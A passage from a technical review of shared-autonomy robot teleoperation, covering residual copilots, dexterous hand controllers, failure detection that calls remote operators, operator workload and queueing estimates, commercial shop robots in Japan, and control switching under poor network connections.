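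A lower mental load might matter more than speed if it lets operators work for longer. Cui and colleagues argue that their system greatly reduces this load, but they report no workload questionnaire. Their results show that assisted recordings are quicker to make and good enough to learn from. Because they did not also train a whole-robot model on fully manual recordings, the results do not show whether assisted recordings are better for training.

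### Adding a correction to the operator's command

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce the Residual Copilot in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*. The copilot is a small network trained for one task, not a foundation model. It adds a correction, or "residual", to the operator's command, an approach that Schaff and Walter (2020) applied to assistance in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*.

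The operator moves a small copy of the robot arm, and its pose sets a target position $p_{\text{op}}$ and orientation $R_{\text{op}}$ for the robot's gripper. The copilot supplies a shift Δp and a small rotation ΔR, and the robot moves towards

$$p = p_{\text{op}} + \Delta p, \qquad R = \Delta R\, R_{\text{op}}.$$

It can also adjust how far the gripper opens. If the operator lowers a peg 3 millimetres to the left of its hole, the copilot can add 3 millimetres to the right and leave the downward movement unchanged. If the operator's and robot's commands were blended equally, a robot that aimed exactly at the hole would remove only half of the error, and the peg would still hit the rim.

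### From five minutes of data to a trained assistant

The copilot learns by trial and error, which takes far more attempts than a person could make. Sha and colleagues therefore built an artificial operator and trained the copilot with it in simulation.

A person is first recorded doing the task on the real robot, for less than five minutes in total. The artificial operator then uses a nearest-neighbour method: it finds one of the closest matches to the current situation in the recording and copies what the person did over the next 5 to 15 steps. It also adds noise that rises and falls gradually, so that its mistakes last for several steps, as a person's tend to.

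A nearest-neighbour lookup always starts from something a person did. Training a network to imitate the person would be a more obvious choice, but the copilot's corrections take the gripper to places missing from the recordings, where such a network can produce movements no person would make.

The researchers also used the recordings to tune the simulator until the simulated arm moved like the real one. They then trained the copilot by reinforcement learning. Its input was 35 numbers, including the gripper's position, the positions of the parts, the operator's command and the copilot's own last correction. It earned 30 points for success and lost 50 for a failure, such as dropping the part early. Smaller penalties discouraged strong contact forces, tilting, jerky corrections and large departures from the operator's command.

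To prepare it for the real robot, the researchers varied the simulated controller's settings by up to 5% and added errors of about 2 millimetres to the parts' positions. On the real robot, a camera and tracking software estimate those positions, and a force sensor at the wrist lets the arm give way when it presses too hard.

### Nuts, gears and pegs

Sixteen male students aged 20 to 30 took part in the user study. Twelve beginners did either peg insertion or gear meshing, which meant fitting a gear onto a shaft between other gears. Four experienced operators threaded a large nut onto a bolt and turned it by at least 180 degrees. All sixteen alternated between direct teleoperation and the copilot. An attempt failed if the operator dropped the part or pressed hard enough to exceed the robot's force limit.

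The project's website gives these comparisons of the same person with and without help:

| Task | Attempts per person with each method | Measure | Direct teleoperation | Residual Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut threading | 5 | Success | 40% | 100% |
| Gear meshing | 10 | Average time | 16.4 s | 10.9 s |
| Peg insertion | 8 | Average time | 26.0 s | 18.1 s |

The nut-threading result is probably a favourable case. It reflects two successes in five attempts without help and five in five with it, while the researchers report an improvement of up to 30% in the study. The copilot cut completion time by about a third for gears and 30% for pegs. Success rates also rose in all three tasks, and participants reported less workload and more satisfaction with the copilot.

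Participants knew which method they were using, and their instructions told them to concentrate on coarse movements because the copilot would correct small errors and complete the insertion. This may have influenced their ratings, though people would also use the system this way in practice.

Simulations show how much the benefit depends on the operator. The table gives average progress in nut threading over 1,000 attempts, where 100% means that the nut reached its final angle. The guided diffusion model and the artificial expert both learned from successful runs with the Residual Copilot. The diffusion model uses the operator's command much as Assistron does.

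| Artificial operator | No help | Guided diffusion | Residual Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour method | 16% | 27% | 81% |
| Network imitating a person | 3% | 34% | 21% |
| Expert | 61% | 28% | 74% |
| Expert who often repeats old commands | 49% | 24% | 65% |
| Expert with added noise | 24% | 25% | 69% |

The Residual Copilot did best with the operator it had trained with, and far less well with the network that imitated an operator. It could also hinder a skilled operator, lowering the expert's progress in peg insertion from 99% to 93%. Guided diffusion made the expert much worse at threading nuts. Sha and colleagues conclude that guidance can pull a model away from good actions when the operator's commands are poor. The same problem could affect methods like Assistron's, but the experiment used a small model and a task with much tighter tolerances.

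### Why easier control produces better training data

Suppose an operator tries to fit a gear onto a shaft, misses, backs away, turns the wrist and tries again. The attempt eventually succeeds, so it goes into the training set, and a model that imitates it also learns to miss and back away. Another operator may recover from the same mistake differently, which gives the model conflicting examples of what to do in nearly the same position. An assistant that prevents the first miss removes this variation.

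The Columbia team tested this with gear meshing. They trained one policy on recordings from direct teleoperation and another on recordings made with the copilot, then ran each 20 times without an operator. When the recordings came from equal numbers of attempts, the policy trained on direct teleoperation grasped the gear 7 times and inserted it once. The policy trained on assisted recordings grasped it 18 times and inserted it 11 times.

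Some of that difference could come from the larger number of successful recordings the copilot produced, so the researchers repeated the test with 34 successful recordings for each policy. The policy trained on direct teleoperation grasped the gear 6 times and never inserted it, while the policy trained on copilot recordings grasped it 19 times and inserted it 9 times. This suggests that the quality of the recordings made a large difference, at least in this task.

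Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a robot hand in *NestDex*. As in the ByteDance system, the operator moves the arm and trained policies move the fingers. But the operator also uses a lever to control how far the fingers progress through a skill, such as grasping tongs or pressing a button. Pushing the lever forward continues the movement, and pulling it back reverses it. When the lever returns to the start, a vision-language model uses the wrist camera's image to select the next skill. Training each skill takes only ten recordings.

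One operator made 20 attempts at each of six tasks with NestDex and 20 with a camera that tracked the operator's own hand. Every attempt with NestDex succeeded, while hand tracking succeeded 0% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers then trained policies on 20 successful recordings from each method, except on tasks where hand tracking had never succeeded.

| Task | Success after training on hand tracking | Success after training on NestDex |
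|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bin | 40% | 60% |
| Move two blocks at once | 20% | 80% |
| Move an ingredient, then the pot | 75% | 85% |

All of these recordings came from a single operator, so the gain may differ for other people. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes earlier systems that repeatedly use a weak assistant to collect better demonstrations, then train a more capable assistant on them.

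### When the assistant's habits enter the data

In ByteDance's recordings, the hand model produces every finger movement. It learned from the grasps of a smaller network, which learned from a rule and from people. The whole-robot model therefore learns finger movements from a model that itself learned from another model. If the hand model always grips a mug around the body, the whole-robot model will have no examples of gripping it by the handle. Discarding failed attempts does not remove a grip that usually works. The corrections have the same limitation, because operators made them through the same interface, with the hand model moving the fingers.

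Cui and colleagues similarly criticize recordings produced by motion planners, arguing that the planner's constraints shape the data, which then lack the tricks a person would use. The criticism also applies to their own finger data, though less strongly, because people supplied some of the original grasps.

Another problem is that the whole-robot model has to imitate the hand model's reactions to fingertip pressure without receiving touch data. Its only inputs are images, joint positions and the instruction. When the team added touch to these inputs, success fell from 95% to 82%. They suspect the drop came from accidental contacts while the arm is reaching, such as a finger brushing the table.

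Operators may also adapt to the assistant. If the hand grasps well from above and badly from the side, they will learn to approach from above, and the recordings will contain few grasps from the side. Sha and colleagues list changes in operators' behaviour as a limitation of their method, because their artificial operator copies people who worked without help. Consistent recordings are easier to learn from, but they can leave a policy with fewer ways to recover when conditions change.

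### DexterityGen: finger control from coarse commands

The ByteDance hand model only grasps. Using a screwdriver also requires turning it within the hand, and the operator needs some control over the fingers to do that. *DexterityGen* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that converts coarse finger commands from a glove into movements that keep hold of the object.

They trained it on simulated robot hands moving objects from one grasp to another. The data amount to 31.7 years of experience, which took 300 hours of graphics-processor time to generate. From these, a diffusion model learned which fingertip movements Δx are plausible in a given hand state o. At run time, the controller favours movements that are both plausible and close to the operator's command $\Delta x_{\text{op}}$:

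$$p(\Delta x \mid o)\; e^{-\text{Dist}(\Delta x,\,\Delta x_{\text{op}})}.$$

Dist is the squared distance between the two movements. The product has the same form as Assistron's posterior. Sha and colleagues based their guided diffusion comparison on this method.

If an operator lifts a finger that is supporting the object, the controller keeps the finger in place. It can also block a command to open the hand, so the operator has to switch it off to let go of something. Two people tried to turn objects to a given orientation in the robot's hand, and succeeded in 44 of 80 attempts with the controller and none of 80 without it. Longer tasks remained difficult, with 3 successes in 20 attempts using a screwdriver and 4 in 20 using a syringe. The controller has no camera or touch sensors, and most screwdriver attempts failed before the tool was aligned with the bolt.

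*DexFLEX* (Wan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added touch sensors and a network that predicts how each candidate movement would change the contacts. The controller can then reject a movement that matches the command but would loosen the grip. Two operators tried six tasks with tools and other objects, including hammering and flipping toast. They succeeded in 29.2% of attempts without help, 52.5% with a version of DexterityGen and 78.3% with DexFLEX. Successful attempts took slightly longer with DexFLEX (32.0 seconds) than without help (27.5 seconds).

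### What a new task requires

ByteDance's hand model can often grasp a new object without further training. A new kind of finger movement would need new recordings and more fine-tuning. The team has not tested the system on tool use or on turning objects within the hand. DexterityGen covers many movements within the hand, but it needed a very large amount of simulated practice to do so.

The Residual Copilot needs only a few minutes of human data for a new task, but someone also has to build a simulation with accurate models of the parts, define the finished position and train a new network. The robot then has to track the parts while it works. This is reasonable for a factory that fits the same gear thousands of times. It is much less practical for a household robot that switches jobs every few minutes and handles objects such as towels, which have no fixed shape to model.

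In return, the copilot can help with fits of less than a millimetre, whereas ByteDance's whole-robot model only had to drop objects into a basket. No experiment has compared a VLA-based assistant with the Residual Copilot on the same parts, so the size of the copilot's advantage in precision is unknown.

A general model can also be combined with a correction trained for the task. Microsoft researchers trained a small residual policy in simulation and added its corrections to a VLA's actions rather than to a person's commands. Average success over five tasks on a real robot rose from 42% to 76%, with the VLA unchanged. The researchers could then retrain the VLA on the corrected runs without further teleoperation.

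## ARMADA: robots that work alone and call an operator when they fail

In the systems described so far, one operator looks after one robot. SAPS needs an operator who watches throughout, and Assistron calls its operator for every grasp and release. One operator can supervise several robots only if each works alone most of the time and software detects when one is failing.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each robot runs its policy alone while a detector compares the run with recorded demonstrations. When the run strays too far from all of them, the robot puts a request in a queue. The next free operator takes the oldest request, corrects the problem by teleoperation and lets the robot continue. The team later retrains the policy on the corrections, so it should need fewer of them.

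The policy is a diffusion model initially trained on 50 demonstrations of a single task. It is not a foundation model, although it uses a large pretrained network, DINOv2, to process the camera images. The tasks were pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel.

### Detecting a failure during the run

The policy's image network turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The detector, called FLOAT, matches the embeddings from the current run with those from each demonstration. It uses optimal transport, a method for pairing up two collections at the lowest total cost:

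$$\lambda = \min_n \sum_i \sum_j \mu^{n}_{ij}\; c(e^{n}_i, b_j).$$

Here $e^n_i$ is the embedding at moment i of demonstration n, $b_j$ is the embedding at moment j of the run, and c increases with the difference between them. The weights $\mu^n_{ij}$ determine which moments are matched. The detector chooses the weights that minimize the weighted sum of c, while giving every moment of the run the same total weight and doing the same for the moments of the demonstration. It repeats this for each demonstration and keeps the lowest sum, so the robot only has to resemble one demonstration.

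Suppose a demonstration has three moments: the gripper above the mug, the gripper around the mug, and the mug on its hook. In a successful run, each moment matches its counterpart at a cost of 0.05, and λ is 0.05. In another run, the mug falls, so the last image shows an empty hook and costs 0.5 to match. Each pair has a weight of one third, which gives a λ of 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers set the alarm threshold using 30 attempts by the robot. They choose a high percentile of the λ values from the successful attempts, such as the 95th, so that most successful attempts stay below the threshold. They also adjust the threshold during these 30 attempts when the detector misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

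Matching whole sequences makes FLOAT less sensitive to a single odd image. On the mug task, FLOAT was 80.2% accurate, while a simpler detector that compared only the current image with the demonstrations was 51.5% accurate. However, a slow success can look like a failure. In one run, the robot set off the alarm by taking unusually long to grasp the mug, but then hung it up correctly. FLOAT can also react late, because it can detect a failure only after the run has visibly gone wrong.

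### Rewinding before the correction

An operator cannot correct some failures by moving the arm, such as when the robot tips over the cup of marbles. ARMADA therefore moves the robot back to where it was when λ was last at or below a fifth of its value at the alarm. If λ was 0.5 at the alarm, the robot returns to where it was when λ was last 0.1 or less. Meanwhile, a person restores the objects by hand.

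Rewinding also improves the training data. The operator's correction starts from a situation that the policy normally reaches, so the policy can learn what to do there instead of how to recover a mug lying on its side. When Yu and colleagues removed rewinding, retraining helped much less. But someone has to be in the room to pick up the marbles, so the method is less useful for robots that work far from people.

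### What 95% accuracy means for an operator

Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% over the four tasks, more than 20 percentage points higher than the best earlier detector's. They define accuracy as the average of two rates: the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not.

A more detailed comparison covers two of the tasks. For the marbles, the two rates were 97.8% and 91.3%, an accuracy of 94.5%. For the mug, they were 78.0% and 82.5%. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average accuracy across all four would be only 93.7%, so the headline figure probably comes from different runs.

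How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. The next table applies the two rates for the mug task to 100 runs.

| Runs that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 53% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 19% |

When the robot fails in half its runs, most alarms are real, but when it fails in only 5% of them, four out of five alarms from an equally accurate detector are false. As the policy improves, the detector must improve too, or the operator will spend most of the time answering false alarms. ARMADA sets a new threshold in every round, which may help, but this cannot remove the overlap between slow successes and early failures.

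### Fewer interventions in each round

The researchers compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier system in which a person watches the robot throughout and takes over when necessary. Sirius also retrains its policy on the person's corrections and gives them extra weight. Both systems went through three rounds of trials, with retraining after the first and second.

With ARMADA, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because rewinding gave the operator extra work in the first round. Its average success rate rose by 25.9 points, more than four times the rise with Sirius. Most of the difference came from hanging the mug and folding the towel, two tasks on which Sirius hardly improved. Some failures remained after retraining because the policy misjudged the mug's orientation or the gripper's depth, and more corrections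 may not fix such perception errors.

The team also ran three towel-folding robots at once, each with different distracting objects around it, and retrained the policy after each of three 20-minute sessions. Together, the robots produced more than twice as much correction data as one robot in the same time, and the policy improved steadily in a fourth setting it had not been trained in. Three robots is still a small fleet, and FLOAT cannot monitor a new task without demonstrations of it.

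*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger fleet of sixteen two-armed robots, which shared one pretrained VLA built like π0.5. They worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The model learned by reinforcement learning from its own successes and failures as well as from corrections. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, its average score was 95%. On the four longest tasks it scored 91%, compared with 68% for a model trained only on demonstrations. Those four tasks gave partial credit, so their scores are not the shares of runs completed without error. But people still had to watch the robots and decide when to intervene.

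### Handing control back

After correcting a mistake, an operator also has to decide when the robot can continue. Returning control too early causes another failure, and waiting too long wastes the operator's time. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) automate both this decision and the decision to give the operator control. They tested their method on a pair of robot arms, with policies trained on 30 demonstrations per task.

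Their system stores the camera images and action chunks from the training data. It then checks each new chunk that the policy proposes in two ways. The visual score s measures how closely the current images match similar moments in the stored data, and the action score r measures how far the proposed chunk is from what the robot did at those moments. The system accepts the chunk if

$$s \ge \theta_s \quad\text{and}\quad r \le \theta_r .$$

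While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions without moving the arms. It regains control after two acceptable proposals in a row and loses it after two unacceptable ones.

The thresholds for taking control away from the policy differ from those for giving it back. Tang and Zhi set both using six successful demonstrations held out of the training data. Each threshold for taking control away rejects the worst 5% of the scores from these demonstrations, while each threshold for giving it back rejects the worst 30%. The policy therefore needs better scores to regain control than to keep it. A thermostat similarly avoids constant switching around 20 degrees by turning the heating on at 19 and off at 21.

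While the policy is in control, the system searches only the stored data for the current stage of the task and a little ahead, because images from different stages can look alike. If the robot keeps missing a grasp, the search eventually reaches the end of the stored runs and the system calls the operator. This moving search caught a repeated missed grasp in all ten test runs, compared with three of ten without it. While the operator is in control, the system searches all the data, since the operator may have completed several steps.

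To test the handovers, the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres just as the robot was about to open its lid. In ten such runs, AutoIntervene always called the operator and always returned control after the correction. It raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed runs. An earlier method, which used the same threshold for calling the operator and returning control, interrupted nine of its ten undisturbed runs. The test covered only one task and few runs, and a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about an 11% chance of raising no false alarms in ten runs.

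Corrections were also efficient training data. The averages below cover seven tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, after two rounds of corrections.

| Training data | Success without help | Additional operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Corrections, with the operator choosing when to switch | 68.6% | 180 s |
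| Corrections, with AutoIntervene choosing | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep control after the problem is solved, which adds recordings of things the policy can already do. The times include only the periods when the operator was steering. An operator who decides when to switch also has to watch the robot, so the real saving in attention could be larger.

### Asking only when a person can help

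ARMADA and AutoIntervene call an operator when the robot is doing badly, whether or not the operator can do better. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a system to base the decision on both the robot's performance and whether the operator can improve on it. Their robot explored unknown terrain instead of handling objects, and the operator helped by placing points on a map for it to drive to.

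The system learned by reinforcement learning from 134 recorded sessions in a simulator. It received a point for each step in which the robot explored new ground and lost one for each step in which the robot did not. It earned 6 to 11 points for a call for help if the operator's intervention led to progress, and lost a point if the intervention achieved nothing or the robot would have managed without it. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. It mostly called for help when it predicted little progress without it, especially if it also predicted that an intervention would be useful.

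Twenty people, mostly beginners, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. They also had to check labels on objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch its route all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with the learned system. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

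| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system led to 14% more explored ground and 37% fewer alerts than the fixed rule, and participants reported less workload. All three differences were statistically significant. More than a third of the learned system's alerts still did not lead to a useful intervention, and operators who receive many needless alerts may start to ignore them.

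A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have freed itself anyway, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help from a simulated operator. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help. The researchers did not test the system with several robots competing for one operator, but leave this for later work.

### How many robots can one operator serve?

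Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, give a simple estimate of an operator's load. If N robots each work alone for a time $T_{\text{auto}}$ and need $T_{\text{int}}$ of an operator's time during that period, the operator is busy for a share

$$\rho_N = N\,\frac{T_{\text{int}}}{T_{\text{auto}}}.$$

They measured the two times with a single robot that taught itself difficult tasks by practising the reverse. For example, it learned to fit a disk onto a rod from reversed recordings of taking the disk off. The robot alternated between doing the task and undoing it, and an operator stepped in only when it failed to reset the scene.

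| Task | Robot working alone | Operator's time | Load from one robot | Load from ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 3.1% | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 2.2% | 22.3% |

On the test tube task, about 32 robots would keep one operator busy all the time. By the same reasoning, an Assistron operator, who is active 56.5% of the time, could not fully serve two robots.

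The load is an average, however, and one robot can fail and wait while the operator helps another of the ten. A standard queueing model estimates how often this would happen with the test-tube figures, assuming that robots fail at random and independently, that interventions vary in length, and that one operator answers calls in the order they arrive.

| Robots | Load from the formula | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait, in interventions |
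|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 27% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 62% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 92% | 80% | 2.9 |

With ten robots, the operator is idle more than two thirds of the time, yet robots have to wait for help on about one call in four. With 30 robots, the typical wait is as long as three interventions. Waiting matters little if the robot is holding a test tube, but more if it is holding a leaking bottle or blocking a doorway.

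Real failures are also not independent. If a supplier changes the shape of a bottle, every robot that handles it may fail on the same morning. The formula leaves out the time an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar scene before acting.

The figures from Qiao and colleagues are also low because nobody had to correct the robot when it failed at the difficult task itself, since those attempts were only practice. After training, it still failed in 25% of its test-tube attempts, and a robot doing useful work would have to call someone each time. At that rate, the 60 practice attempts would have included 15 failures. If an operator took 20 seconds to correct each one, the total would be 300 seconds, a load of 22% for one robot and 220% for ten. Whether one operator can serve ten robots therefore depends mainly on how often the policy fails, and less on how well the system distributes the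 calls.

### Remote staff for shop robots in Japan

The Tokyo company Telexistence already runs robots this way. Its machines stand behind the drinks shelves of convenience stores and move bottles and cans into place. Rest of World, a news site, described the arrangement in an article that Human Progress republished as *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. The robots have worked in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores since 2022, and employees of another company, Astro Robotics, monitor them around the clock from Manila. If a robot drops a can, an employee puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it. A poor connection can make it harder for operators this far away to take over.

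The automatic part did not begin as a foundation model. NVIDIA, which supplies some of the hardware, describes an early version with several AI models, including one that identifies the drinks. Telexistence later announced a partnership with Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. According to their statement, the robots already automated most of the restocking, but remote operators had to handle errors, such as drinks that had fallen over on the shelves, because there were too many kinds of error to program a response to each. The partners plan to train VLAs on recordings of the operators' work so that the robots can eventually recover by themselves. The foundation model is therefore meant to replace the operator in the difficult cases, which Assistron leaves to the operator.

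Telexistence also uses VLAs in newer robots that work at the till, according to its cloud provider, AWS (*Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*). Operators produce the training data for these models by driving the robots through real tasks. In September 2025, Telexistence and Seven-Eleven Japan said they aim to put a humanoid robot with a VLA into stores in 2029 (Telexistence, 2025).

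Slashdot's summary of the Rest of World article says that about 60 workers monitor the robots and intervene "about 4% of the time", which could mean 4% of the working time or 4% of the tasks. Aruco, a French site that also draws on Rest of World, says that one operator can supervise up to about 50 robots.

The operators' load depends on what the 4% figure means. If each robot needed help for 4% of its working time, 50 robots would keep two operators fully busy, so one person could not serve them. The whole workforce might still manage, but with little in reserve. With 40-hour weeks, about 14 of the 60 workers would be on duty at any moment, and an average of 12 of the 300 robots would need help. If the robots instead need help with 4% of their tasks, and most problems take only a few seconds to fix, the load could be much lower.

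Other commercial figures are similarly hard to compare. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) repeats the company's claim that a system using one of its models worked alone 92% of the time. If an operator had to steer for the other 8%, one person could serve at most 12 such robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time. The ARMADA paper explains how failures and false alarms were counted, so its results are easier to check than a single percentage from a company.

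FamilyMart now plans to install the drink-stocking robots in all its Japanese stores, starting in 2027. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) reports that the chain estimates they will cut the time employees spend stocking drinks by 70%. Employees still have to fill the shelves that the robot takes the drinks from. An anonymous commenter quoted in the article, who claimed to have worked with the robot, said that it "bugs out a lot" and that each time they had to use a tablet or call someone. One comment doesn't show how common the problem is, but a count of remote interventions would leave out this work by shop staff.

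## TEAR: dividing control when the network is slow

A robot that calls an operator after a failure, as in ARMADA, needs a connection good enough for the operator to help. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a system for intermittent connections, called Task-Evidence Authority Routing. A VLA runs on the robot, and a small program beside it decides whether the VLA or the remote operator controls the arm.

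### Acting on an old picture

With a delay, the operator sees where the gripper was a moment ago, and the robot carries out what the operator wanted a moment ago. Suppose a gripper is moving sideways at 10 centimetres per second, and the operator wants to stop it above a cup. The round-trip delay is half a second, split equally between video and commands. When the picture shows the gripper above the cup, the real gripper is already 2.5 centimetres past it. The operator lets go of the joystick at once, but the command takes another quarter of a second to arrive, so the gripper stops 5 centimetres past the cup. If the operator steers back at the same speed and again waits until the picture shows the gripper above the cup, it stops 5 centimetres past the cup on the other side.

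The overshoot is the speed multiplied by the round-trip delay.

| Round-trip delay | Overshoot at 10 cm/s | Highest speed that keeps it to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.5 cm | 20 cm/s |
| 250 ms | 2.5 cm | 4 cm/s |
| 500 ms | 5 cm | 2 cm/s |
| 3 s | 30 cm | 0.3 cm/s |

The first three delays come from the TEAR tests. The last is the delay that Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues (2026) imposed on a robot in a mock lunar landscape in *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly*. Practised operators overshoot less because they stop early to allow for the delay, while operators who react slowly overshoot more.

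Delay makes operators much slower. In a simulation in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), operators took about 13 seconds to bring a gripper to a 2-centimetre target. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds raised this to 26 seconds, and 800 milliseconds raised it to 62. Once the delay was below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further made little difference. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people drove a simulated robot along a route. Their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

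The network causes only part of this delay. The Maniformer team found that some software filters that smooth the operator's movements take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute but make the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds. Video can also take longer to arrive than commands. Before Dinc and colleagues added the artificial delay, a command between their two sites, 760 kilometres apart, took about 10 milliseconds and a video image took about 68.

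### The model's own computing time

Even with a perfect connection, a VLA acts on a slightly old image because it needs time to compute its actions. *PhyAI* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the time from camera image to action into capturing the image, transferring it, waiting for a free processor, running the model and passing the actions to the robot's controller. Putting the model on the robot removes the network part of the transfer but none of the other steps.

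*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) timed VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit on a robot. GR00T N1.7, the NVIDIA model that TEAR used on a real arm, took 119 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, or 46 with faster software and less precise arithmetic. π0.5 took 318 milliseconds, or 44 with similar changes. A robot can avoid much of this wait by computing the next chunk while it moves.

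It cannot hide a lost connection in the same way, because the operator's next command is unknown until it arrives. A VLA in a distant data centre would not help either, because the fault that cut off the operator could also cut off the model.

### What TEAR measures

TEAR's network evidence consists of the delay of the operator's commands, the variation in that delay (jitter) and the share of commands that never arrive. On the real robot, the software estimates all three from the commands' arrival times and gaps in their numbering.

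The task evidence consists of four scores based on camera images. They represent progress towards the goal, lack of movement, contact between gripper and target, and signs of an undesired state. TEAR computes all four with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. For each score except lack of movement, it compares the image with two opposite sentences. For progress, they might be "the duck is on the plate" and "the duck is on the table". If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the image's similarities to the two, the score is

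$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(s_+ - s_-)}},$$

where λ is a fixed scale. With a λ of 100 and similarities of 0.27 and 0.26 (invented numbers), the score is 73%, so a small difference in similarity has a large effect.

To detect a lack of movement, TEAR compares CLIP's embeddings of recent images, without using any sentences, and counts how many were almost the same as the one before. When the scene is still, high progress suggests that the robot has finished, and low progress suggests that it is stuck.

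These scores are weak evidence on their own. In ten recorded runs, average progress was 0.53 in the successful runs and 0.49 in the failed ones, and contact was 0.98 and 0.97. Lack of movement distinguished the two groups better, at 0 in the successful runs and 0.13 in the failed ones.

### When control changes hands

At any moment, either the operator or the VLA has full control, so a late command never mixes with the model's current action.

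Zhang and colleagues recorded an expert switching by hand between teleoperation and the VLA, then trained a small neural network to predict those switches, rather than writing a rule such as "switch when the delay passes 300 milliseconds". The neural network's inputs are the network evidence, the task evidence, the arm's joint positions and whether the operator or the VLA is in control. The version tested on recordings uses the last 16 readings (about a quarter of a second at the simulator's 60 readings a second) to estimate how likely the expert is to switch within the next 10 (a sixth of a second).

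When this score reaches 0.40, control switches from the operator to the VLA, or from the VLA back to the operator. The next switch can happen only after the score has fallen below 0.30 and at least 20 readings have passed, which takes two thirds of a second on the real arm. No separate rule checks that the connection has recovered, so the neural network has to learn that condition from the expert's examples.

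The neural network learned the expert's timing only partly. The researchers tested it on ten new simulated runs, across which the expert had switched seven times. The published rates imply that the neural network predicted six switches, two of which matched the expert's. The best simple rule predicted 28, three of which matched. A prediction had to fall within a tenth of a second of the real switch to count as a match, so some of the others may have been only slightly early or late.

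Delay, jitter and lost commands all rose significantly before the expert handed control to the VLA, but none of the four image scores changed significantly before the expert took it back. TEAR therefore has much better evidence for when to switch to the VLA than for when to return control to the operator.

### Tests on an unreliable connection

The robot had to put oranges on a plate in simulation, and yellow toy ducks on a plate with a real SO-101, a small low-cost arm. Each setting had its own fine-tuned version of GR00T and its own switching network. The researchers imposed three levels of connection trouble in software and updated the level every eight seconds.

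| Level | Round-trip delay | Jitter | Commands lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 ms | 4 ms | 0% |
| Poor | 250 ms | 50 ms | 25% |
| Worst | 500 ms | 100 ms | 100% |

At the worst level no command arrives, so the nominal delay is irrelevant. The real arm holds its position after half a second without a fresh command.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times in each setting. Human operators took part, but the paper does not say how many, and it lists tests with more operators as future work.

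| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Average time, simulation | Average time, real arm | Steps under teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 90% | 100% | 15.3 s | 28.3 s | 100% |
| VLA alone | 60% | 50% | 33.4 s | 59.5 s | 0% |
| TEAR | 90% | 90% | 45.2 s | 63.7 s | 19.8% (simulation), 27.4% (real) |

TEAR completed more runs than the VLA alone, though ten runs is a small sample. On the real arm, the 95% confidence intervals for the completion rate overlap, at 60% to 98% for TEAR and 24% to 76% for the VLA.

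The saving in the operator's work is smaller than it looks, because TEAR took so much longer. Steering for 27.4% of a 63.7-second run takes about 17 seconds, compared with 28 for teleoperation throughout. In simulation, the figures are about 9 and 15 seconds. The operator therefore steered for roughly 40% less time, while the share of steps fell by 73% to 80%. (These are estimates, since the times cover only successful runs and the shares cover all of them.)

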